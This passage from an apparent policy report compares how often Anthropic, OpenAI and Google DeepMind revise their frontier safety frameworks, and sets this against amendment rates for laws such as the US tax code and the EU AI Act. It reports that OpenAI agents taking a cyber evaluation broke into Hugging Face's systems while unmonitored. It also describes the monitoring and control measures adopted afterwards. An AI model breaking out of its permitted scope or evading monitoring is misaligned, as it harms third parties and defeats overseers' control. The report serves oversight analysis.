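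In version 3.2, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to require an external review of a Risk Report. The trust must also approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. Unless the trust requires one, Anthropic must get a full external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

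Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to follow the threat more closely. Under version 2.1, a model met the threshold if it substantially helped moderately resourced state programmes. A model now meets it if it can replace scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could use it to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must also have the potential to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new definition gives testers a specific obstacle to examine, the shortage of experts, but they must still judge whether a model has removed it.

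In version 3.4, Anthropic also reduced the number of people who see complete Risk Reports. It had promised to share unredacted reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest of that group receives versions with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the evidence. This matters for oversight because the company relies partly on employees to object if the public version conceals something important. However, Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public version, at least in general terms. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the policy changes since the previous report.

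### Changes to the Roadmap

When Anthropic issued version 3.1 on 2 April 2026, it also announced that it had launched its "moonshot" projects, which explore unconventional ways to secure its systems. It replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the projects. It had also completed an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

Another goal was to find jailbreaks, or ways round the safeguards, as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's paid bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and expressed only moderate confidence in meeting it. On its page of previous goals, Anthropic reports that it completed this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison used its filters against biological weapons. This is evidence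 that the Roadmap included at least one difficult target, though the company set the goal and graded the result itself.

The October Roadmap also addressed the pace of AI development. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic suggested that rules against releasing dangerous models might need to be combined with measures on the speed of research. It plans to publish a policy framework on the subject by 15 January 2027.

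### The automated-R&D threshold in November 2026

Anthropic's position on the threshold changed within two weeks, mostly in the documents for its planned share offering. Zinner compared the successive filings with the company's other statements:

- **26 October:** Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards.
- **2 November:** It wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also admitted that it had failed to notice such an acceleration in time in the past.
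- **9 November:** In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document describing the model and its tests, it judged that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.
- **10 November:** It stated that it had met the threshold, on the basis of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The last two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to decide based on expected acceleration. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof would act late. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast, and Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

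Anthropic's earlier assessment, in the August Risk Report, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR examined that assessment with access to confidential data. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, and thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought after reading METR's wider report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

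Better wording alone could not have settled this disagreement. METR estimated that the pace of benchmark progress had increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. The policy requires a factor of two, which is near the middle of that range. Anthropic also has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

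It is also unclear which obligations the November decision triggered. Anthropic's own plans for this threshold include keeping records of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. External review becomes compulsory only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model, and Anthropic had just concluded that Mythos 5.2 was not one. The commitment to delay when Anthropic is ahead can apply to a model it is about to build, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

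Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, had promised on 5 November to publish the company's own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the RSP (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That month, chief executive Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for laws that would limit the speed of AI development and prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

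Amodei also announced that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the start of training from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei described the delay as a precaution and said no incident had prompted it.

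None of these announcements seems to have led to a new version of the RSP by 4 December.

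## How often OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers revised

By 4 December 2026, OpenAI had reissued its Preparedness Framework once, and Google DeepMind had reissued its Frontier Safety Framework three times. OpenAI gives a "last updated" date on its current framework and Google DeepMind gives a publication date, so the intervals below use those dates rather than effective dates.

### OpenAI's second version

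OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December 2023. It replaced this first edition 484 days later, on 15 April 2025, with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which changed the list of risks and how the company judges them.

| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks tracked | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
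| Grades | Low, medium, high and critical | High and critical |
| Condition for release | A score of medium or lower after safeguards | For a model at high or above, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | A score of high or lower after safeguards | For a model at critical, safeguards during development as well, and a halt until OpenAI has specified what they must achieve |

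OpenAI now tracks a type of capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
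- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools that existed in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could stop it after the triggering event.

OpenAI used the criteria to revise its old categories. It split model autonomy into three parts and kept only self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, as a tracked risk. The other two, a model's ability to act for long periods without direction and its ability to survive or copy itself without help, became "research categories", which the company studies but does not yet consider measurable enough to track. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological threats into this group. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so it could not study the risk fully on its own, and that anyone building a weapon would still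 need fissile material.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. It said the risk did not fit the criteria, but did not specify which of the five criteria it failed to meet. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI also changed how it checks safeguards. Under the beta, it reran the same capability tests with the safeguards switched on, a method it came to regard as flawed. Its staff now write a Capabilities Report on what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report on how the model could still cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group.

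OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the changes in version 2 as "targeted improvements", but version 2 counts as a rewrite here because it changed the categories, the grades and the test for release.

### The clause about rivals

Version 2 allows OpenAI to lower its required safeguards in one of the tracked areas if another developer releases a system with high or critical capability and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. Three further conditions then apply:

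1. OpenAI judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It announces publicly that it is making the adjustment.
3. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is that a company's safeguards reduce risk less when anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. OpenAI presented the third condition as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. It would slow such a race but might not prevent one, because two companies with the same rule could take turns weakening their safeguards while staying slightly more protective than a third company. Outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had made the required announcement, but OpenAI itself would judge the effect on overall risk.

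Version 2 also has a less conspicuous provision about rivals. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The three conditions do not apply to that part of the assessment.

Ten months later, Anthropic made its own commitment to delay depend on what competitors do. A rival's behaviour can remove Anthropic's obligation to wait, whereas at OpenAI it can lower the level of protection.

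### How people received version 2

Press coverage concentrated on persuasion. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported in its headline that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's actual change was narrower, since it stopped using persuasion to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release but continued to prohibit political manipulation and study persuasive models. This is still a loss for anyone who wanted a fixed test, because a ban on certain uses applies after a model is released and cannot prevent the release itself.

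A more technical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, was mixed. The reviewer thought the new structure was more sensible and that OpenAI was thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together. The reviewer also welcomed the attention to staff using misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) inside the company. The beta had only one sentence on alignment, which the reviewer found extremely frustrating. But the reviewer judged that the new document "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not stated how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

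The reviewer was particularly worried about the cybersecurity threshold. Cybersecurity is the only one of the three tracked risks for which a high grade specifically requires safeguards against misalignment, and this requirement covers large-scale internal use. If OpenAI set the threshold too high, a capable model could be widely used inside the company before the safeguards were required.

OpenAI said it revised the framework because it was releasing models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated tests that could keep up. It also expected models to become dangerous soon. At the time, it believed that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards, so version 2 covered thresholds the company had not yet reached.

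### How much of the framework dates from 2023

In August 2026, Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dated from December 2023. If so, a reader could reasonably regard version 2 as a light edit and its substance as nearly three years old.

A comparison of the two versions does not support that. The change log in version 2 has twelve entries. OpenAI replaced or split three of the original four risk categories, removed two of the four grades, introduced both reports and dropped the method for scoring a model after safeguards. It also gave safety drills lower priority than continuous testing by staff who try to break the safeguards.

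OpenAI still tests models for specified dangers and ties stronger safeguards to higher grades, as it did in 2023. The Safety Advisory Group still advises the company's leaders, and the label "critical" also dates from 2023. The basic design is arguably from that year, but the rules OpenAI applied in 2026 came mainly from April 2025.

### The promise of August 2026

Two events made OpenAI reconsider those rules. In July 2026, agents taking one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release.

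OpenAI explained its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. It also promised, without giving a date, to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment together and to better reflect future models.

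News reports made the promise sound larger than OpenAI's own statement did. Constantin wrote that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) said it was "rewriting the whole thing". OpenAI described an approach that would build on the current framework and extend beyond it, which could mean either rewriting version 2 or keeping it and adding to it.

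Web and news searches turned up no third version by 4 December. By then, 598 days had passed since the second version, 114 days more than between the first and second. One reissue in the 2.96 years since the first version is a rate of about 0.3 a year.

OpenAI had given readers two reasons to expect a new version sooner. It promised to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially update" it, although a review that changed nothing would satisfy that promise, and the framework does not require OpenAI to publish the result. In version 2, OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached critical capability.

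On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, seven months after the first it treated as high. In tests against a hardened browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the machine. OpenAI made the designation under its existing framework. It had written only that it "expected" an update, so its forecast was wrong, but it broke no rule by not making one.

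The instruction to halt development is harder to assess. Version 2 requires OpenAI to stop developing a critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a critical standard, but the framework contains no such standard. OpenAI instead said in posts that safeguards must prevent attackers from using Astra to exploit critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its systems, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted the large run on 28 August after introducing new requirements.

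OpenAI could argue that this satisfied the rule, because version 2 does not require it to put the standard in the framework. A critic could reply that outsiders can do little to hold the company to a standard described alongside the decision to release a model. For example, in OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that used jailbreaks to seek prohibited cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. This is a large improvement, but version 2 has no pass mark, so a reader cannot tell whether 91.5 per cent was enough or whether 80 per cent would have been. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards as a whole sufficiently minimised the risk.

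### What changed while the text stayed the same

OpenAI's August post and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, show that the company changed its practice considerably in the second half of 2026.

| Subject | Version 2 | Practice announced in August–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of reviews | Before deployment, and earlier if OpenAI foresees a severe risk during development | Before each move to a new stage: from research to internal use, and from internal use to release |
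| Protection against a misaligned model | Required for large-scale internal use of a model with high cyber capability | Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Internet access | Limiting access is one of several possible safeguards | No live internet access during frontier training |
| Evidence of alignment | A report on misalignment safeguards for models at high or critical | Stronger evidence throughout training, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough |

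The change in monitoring addressed a gap that the July incident had exposed. OpenAI had mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier training, not every run in which a model could use tools. Constantin reports that the model that escaped was not being monitored. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The new system inspects a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text, and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference (running of the model) being monitored.

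None of this counts as a revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the company announced the new practices in separate posts. In May 2026, when it published a companion document on legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. Judged by the revision count alone, OpenAI's rules would appear unchanged for 598 days. Anthropic, in contrast, issued a new version of the RSP when it clarified a definition or reduced the number of employees who could read a full report, so some of the difference between the two companies' revision rates comes from where they record changes.

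New rules published in posts are harder for outsiders to track than changes to the framework itself. Version 2 has a change log, and the Safety Advisory Group must review proposed changes to the framework before leadership decides on them. The posts have no common version number, so a reader who wants to know which requirements are in force has to collect the posts in order and work out which statements replaced earlier ones.

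### Google DeepMind's four editions

Google DeepMind has revised more regularly. These are the publication dates and main contents of its framework:

| Version | Published | Days since previous version | Main content or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | – | Capability thresholds in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 263 | Covers deceptive alignment and sets out deployment procedures for misuse risks |
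| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 230 | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation, covers resistance to shutdown and expands risk assessment |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 207 | Adds a lower class of thresholds, merges two areas of risk and raises recommended security |

The mean interval between versions is 233 days and the median is 230. Each interval was shorter than the one before, and all three were well within the year that Google DeepMind allows itself between updates. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found that version 3.1 was still the newest on 23 September, and a news search found no later one. By 4 December, 231 days had therefore passed without a newer version, one day more than the median. The rate over 2.55 years is 1.2 reissues a year.

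Google DeepMind's framework is built mainly around critical capability levels, the thresholds at which a model without further safeguards could create a heightened risk of severe harm. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) summarises the first edition as a set of these levels, with security measures and limits on deployment attached. In AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the summary also covers deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to follow its developers' aims while pursuing others, and Google DeepMind's ways to detect and monitor it.

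Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the definitions of its critical levels in version 3.0 to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. It also described its risk assessments in more detail, including an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) highlighted the new level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations.

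OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework 160 days before Google DeepMind added a related category. The categories differ, since Google DeepMind specifies high-stakes contexts and still labels its level exploratory. But the two companies revised their lists of severe risks in opposite directions, which a count of new versions would not show.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind introduced tracked capability levels below the critical ones, with proportionate safeguards, to cover harm that is significant but not severe. According to Rijo, there are two such levels, one for weapons and one for "stealth and situational awareness", which belongs to the combined area of misalignment and machine learning research. Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, to warn that a model may reach that level before the next scheduled assessment.

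The same edition raised the recommended security for the weapons, cyber and manipulation levels to "Security Level 2+", which Google DeepMind associated with protection against insiders and attackers who do not work for a state. Anthropic, by contrast, had narrowed its ASL-3 standard in May 2025 to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. The other changes in version 3.1 were a fuller account of risk management, a description of internal governance and a glossary.

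An analysis of the new edition, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged it an improvement overall, mainly because of the tracked levels and the higher security standard. It found the governance section thin and objected that the framework still relied on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

According to the analysis, version 3.1 was the only update without a press release. Google DeepMind instead added a note to its September 2025 post on version 3.0. Someone counting announcements could therefore miss version 3.1 or date it seven months too early. Relying on the dated document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), avoids both mistakes.

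All three reissues count here as minor revisions, because critical capability levels, with safeguards attached, have been the core of all four editions. The version numbers 2.0 and 3.0 imply rewrites, but 3.1 comes closest to one in content, because it added a new class of thresholds and merged misalignment with machine learning research. Someone who regarded the new class as a change of structure would count 3.1, the least publicized edition, as the only rewrite.

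### Three thresholds for AI research

All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and their definitions suggest one reason why Anthropic revises more often.

| Developer | When accelerated research crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Progress doubles, under several conditions about its cause and likely continuation |
| OpenAI, version 2, critical | A generation's worth of improvement takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
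| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Use of a model has made AI progress "substantially" faster than its historical rate |

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a criterion based on what a model can do. OpenAI's criterion is a superhuman research agent. Google DeepMind's is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

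Anthropic chose a factor of two and came close to it in 2026, so it had to decide exactly what it was measuring. OpenAI's factor of five is much further from the rates of acceleration that Anthropic and METR have estimated for Anthropic, and Google DeepMind gives no figure to measure against, so neither company has faced the same pressure to clarify its definition. This explains only a few of Anthropic's reissues, but it is a reason not to assume that a definition is better because it has stayed the same.

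### The remaining frameworks

Nine other companies in METR's December 2025 comparison had frameworks: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. The count excludes them because their complete version histories have not been checked. They may have reissued their frameworks, even though they do not appear in the final table.

METR's list doesn't show how often the frameworks were revised, because it gives only the version that was current at the time. Meta or Microsoft could have reissued its framework several times and still have a one-line entry.

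These companies have influenced the revisions of others. OpenAI says in version 2 that Meta's framework helped shape its five criteria, so Meta must have published one by April 2025. OpenAI also notes that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's updated RSP. When developers borrow from each other, one company's revision can prompt another's, so their revisions are not fully independent.

Companies announced most of the frameworks in 2025. Even one published on the first day of that year would have been in force for only 1.9 years by 4 December 2026. Its developer would have had to reissue it twice in that time to come near Google DeepMind's rate and five times to match Anthropic's.

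### Whether frequent revision is an industry pattern

For the three developers with complete histories, the position on 4 December 2026 was as follows:

| Developer | First version | Reissues | Latest version | Median interval (days) | Open interval (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 8 | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 43.5 | 149 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 3 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | 230 | 231 |
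| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 1 | 2, 15 April 2025 | 484 | 598 |

OpenAI's median is simply its one completed interval.

Anthropic accounts for most of the very frequent revision, mainly in 2026. Up to the end of 2025, Anthropic reissued its policy an average of 1.3 times a year, Google DeepMind 1.2 times and OpenAI 0.5 times. In 2026, up to 4 December, Anthropic issued five new versions, Google DeepMind one and OpenAI none.

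If a reissue within 60 days of the previous one counts as part of the same revision, Anthropic's rate falls to 0.9 a year. Google DeepMind's rate stays at 1.2 because its reissues were all more than six months apart, so by this measure it revises slightly more often than Anthropic.

The three companies have reissued their frameworks too few times to establish a lasting difference in habits. The Poisson method used for the RSP gives a range of 0.2 to 3.4 reissues a year for Google DeepMind and almost zero to 1.9 for OpenAI, and both overlap with Anthropic's range of 1.1 to 4.9. A third version from OpenAI would double its number of reissues. Revision about once a year describes two of the three companies reasonably well, but the histories of the other nine could show that Anthropic's burst of revisions or OpenAI's long gap is more typical than it looks.

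## How often statutes and regulations are amended

Most measurements of legal change cover a whole body of law, such as the US tax code or all of Germany's federal statutes. Legislators change something in bodies this large almost every week. A single act is more comparable to a company's safety framework, and it often goes years without amendment.

### Growth of whole codes

*Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) measures the length in words of the federal statutes of the United States and Germany for each year from 1994 to 2018. In both countries the statutes grew by more than half over the period, an average of at least 1.7 per cent a year. Law on social welfare and financial regulation grew fastest. A few subjects shrank, such as German law on war restitution.

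*Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021) added regulations and covered 1998 to 2019. The last column of the table shows its totals as an average rate.

| Body of law | Words in 1998 (millions) | Words in 2019 (millions) | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal statutes | 15.2 | 21.4 | 41% | 1.6% |
| US federal regulations | 43.9 | 84.3 | 92% | 3.2% |
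| German federal statutes | 5.0 | 7.7 | 54% | 2.1% |
| German federal regulations | 3.9 | 5.4 | 39% | 1.6% |

By 2019 US regulations were about four times as long as the statutes. In Germany the statutes were longer and grew faster.

The length of a body of law is a poor substitute for a count of its amendments. A legislature can amend a law without changing its length, or add length by passing a new act that amends nothing. Coupette and colleagues found that German law shrank on every measure between 2005 and 2006, probably because the legislature passed eight statutes in 2006 to clear out old provisions. A measure of growth would miss how active legislators were that year. Katz and colleagues expect legislative activity to be much higher than net growth suggests.

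Katz and colleagues came closer to measuring change by matching units of text smaller than a section from each year to the next. They matched between 94 and 100 per cent of the units. Their method relied on the observation that "most rules do not change most of the time" and accepted some differences in wording, so the share of text that stayed identical may have been lower.

### The US tax code

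The best-known count of actual changes is for the US tax code and comes from the National Taxpayer Advocate, an official who represents taxpayers within the Internal Revenue Service. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The Complexity of the Tax Code* (2008) reported more than 3,250 changes since the beginning of 2001, including over 500 in 2008. In early 2013 Kant, writing for the Tax Foundation, a research group, gave the Advocate's latest figure as 4,680. By about the end of 2016 the Taxpayer Advocate Service was reporting almost 5,900, from a tally by a commercial tax publisher.

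Each of these totals is equivalent to slightly more than one change a day since 2001. The differences between them show that the pace slowed from about 400 changes a year up to 2008 to 360 a year in the next four years and 300 a year in the four after that. The figures are rounded, so the size of the slowdown is approximate.

The tally counts individual changes to the tax code, and one statute can make many of them. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 made more than 100, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. Under the counting rule for safety frameworks, the whole act would be one amendment, so the tax code's total would be far lower.

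The code is also very long, at almost 4 million words in 2013. Congress made about 370 changes a year, or roughly one for every 11,000 words, so a document of that length amended as often per word would change about once a year. The code's length therefore explains much of the daily rate.

### Single acts

Brenner and Fazekas (2021), in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, followed 2,660 laws that France, Hungary, Italy and the UK enacted between 2006 and 2012. By the end of 2012, the four countries had modified 591 of them, or 22 per cent, at least once. This figure understates the share that will eventually be modified, because laws enacted in 2012 had less than a year to change. Dividing the 591 first modifications by the total time the laws spent unmodified gives a rate of roughly 8 per cent a year.

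The risk of a first modification was highest in the first 20 to 30 months after publication and then fell steeply. UK laws were more than twice as likely as those of the other countries to change in any given month. When Brenner and Fazekas included second and later modifications, the risk stayed roughly level as the laws aged. One explanation is that some laws are modified repeatedly while the rest become stable.

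Longer laws changed more often, as did laws passed by a government that was later replaced by one with different politics. Laws that had gone through an impact assessment, a formal study of a proposal's likely costs and benefits, had a rate of first modification 32 to 42 per cent lower than laws that had not. The assessments may have improved the laws, but the study cannot show that they caused the difference, because governments do not choose at random which laws to assess.

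*EU law revisions and legislative drift* (Borghetto and Maeder, 2014) examined the revision histories of 158 major EU acts between 1958 and 2003. Legislators revised some acts soon after enactment and left others unchanged for several years. Major revisions were more likely when decision-makers' preferences had shifted.

*Measuring and Explaining Regulatory Reform in the EU* (Citi and Justesen, 2013) covers whole fields of regulation instead, using all 169 EU acts that governed eight industries, including electricity, telecommunications and air transport, between 1984 and 2012. Each industry averaged 0.7 acts a year, or one every 16 or 17 months. The total includes original acts as well as amending ones, and several acts can govern an industry at the same time, so individual acts were amended less often.

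Citi and Justesen found no significant effect from the left–right balance of the EU's institutions. This may be compatible with Borghetto and Maeder's result, because the two studies measured different things. Borghetto and Maeder tracked major revisions of particular acts, while Citi and Justesen counted the new aims and policy tools that legislation added to an industry each year. In air transport, for example, two regulations from 2008 added one new aim and 15 new tools. Political change could lead legislators to revise an act without increasing the number of tools in it.

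### Why some laws change constantly and others hardly at all

Part of the spread depends on whether one counts changes to a whole code or to a single chapter. The US Code had 2,723 chapters in 2018, according to Katz and colleagues. If Congress changed each chapter once in ten years, it would change about 272 chapters a year, or more than five a week, but a lawyer who worked with only one chapter would see one change in ten years.

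How often a law is amended also depends on its content. Tax law is full of amounts, rates and temporary reliefs, and governments amend it whenever they need money or want to encourage an activity. The expiry date of a temporary relief sets a deadline for legislators to amend the law if they want to keep the relief.

Sanctions lists change even more often, because every decision about a person, company or ship alters the list. The US Treasury adds and removes names throughout the year. A new name changes who is subject to the sanctions but not the rules on frozen assets. Counting each update as an amendment would give a very high rate for a fairly stable set of rules, much as counting Roadmap updates would inflate the rate for Anthropic's policy.

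Laws written in general terms can go much longer without amendment. The Sherman Act of 1890 banned agreements in restraint of trade. Congress has since increased the penalties, but the ban has hardly changed, because the courts decide how it applies to new kinds of business. The effect of a law can therefore change a great deal between amendments, just as OpenAI's practice changed in 2026 while the text of its Preparedness Framework stayed the same. An act may also go unamended because nobody uses it or because legislators cannot agree on how to change it.

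A numerical capability threshold, such as Anthropic's for AI research, is more like tax law than the Sherman Act. A duty to keep risks "acceptable" needs fewer amendments because it leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it.

### How long one change takes

When a US agency amends a significant regulation, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs normally reviews both the proposed rule and the final rule before they are published. Each review can take up to 90 days, or longer in some cases. The agency commonly gives the public 30 to 60 days to comment on the proposal. The final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days for a major rule.

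Two full reviews, a 60-day comment period and a 30-day wait take 270 days in total. The agency must also research and draft the rule and answer the comments, so a substantial rule often takes years. The agency can amend a rule much faster if it has good cause to skip the proposal and comments, as it might in an emergency.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU's AI Act, is an example of the timing of a European regulation. The dates come from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and the law firm Garrigues.

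| Step | Date | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission publishes its proposal | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
| Parliament adopts its amendments | 26 March 2026 | 127 |
| Council undertakes to approve the agreed text | 13 May 2026 | 175 |
| Parliament adopts the text at first reading | 16 June 2026 | 209 |
| Council adopts it | 29 June 2026 | 222 |
| Parliament and Council sign it | 8 July 2026 | 231 |
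| Publication in the Official Journal | 24 July 2026 | 247 |
| Entry into force | 27 July 2026 | 250 |

This was fast for an EU law of this kind, which commonly takes well over a year. The original AI Act took more than three years, from its proposal in April 2021 to its signature in June 2024. Parliament and the Council agreed on the Omnibus at first reading, without needing a second. They also had a deadline, because many of the AI Act's duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force six days before that date.

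The Digital Omnibus was part of a wider programme of amendment. A week before the Commission proposed it, Verfassungsblog's *The Omnibus Road to Constitutional Drift* (2025) reported that the Commission had proposed six omnibus packages since January. The article argues that omnibus acts, which amend several laws at once, undermine the integrity of EU procedure. The Digital Omnibus changed the AI Act and the EU's regulations on aviation safety and machinery. One political decision may therefore change several laws, and those amendments, like closely spaced reissues, are not independent events.

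### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties began to apply in stages, according to the law firm Cooley. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), describes the Omnibus as the first formal set of amendments since the act was adopted in June 2024. The Omnibus took effect 725 days after the act did.

The main postponement concerned "high-risk" systems, which include AI that affects access to jobs, credit or public services. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the act, the EU delayed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in one annex, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Lewis Silkin considers the delay for the listed uses the most consequential change in the Omnibus.

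Other changes altered the rules themselves. The EU added prohibitions on AI-generated intimate imagery and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists a broader legal basis for using personal data to detect bias and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office. According to the independent guide, the EU did not roll back any duty already in force.

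The Omnibus counts here as one amendment, although Orrick picks out eight changes and the guide records eleven. Based on the changes above, it was both a postponement and a substantive amendment, because it gave companies 16 more months to comply with most of the high-risk rules and added new prohibitions. Readers can check this classification against Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks additions and deletions in the text of the act.

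The distinction matters because legislators who postpone a rule may still want the same duty but think that companies or regulators need more time to prepare. In the EU, companies were still waiting for some of the technical standards that would help them comply. For the people the duty protects, however, a long delay has the same effect as a temporary repeal.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado has changed its law more drastically. Its 2024 act imposed duties on developers and users of AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about consumers. The exact dates of its passage and replacement appear in Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, a security company's guide:

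- **17 May 2024:** Colorado enacted the law, with a start date of 1 February 2026.
- **August 2025:** It postponed the start to 30 June 2026.
- **1 May 2026:** State legislators introduced a replacement bill, SB 26-189.
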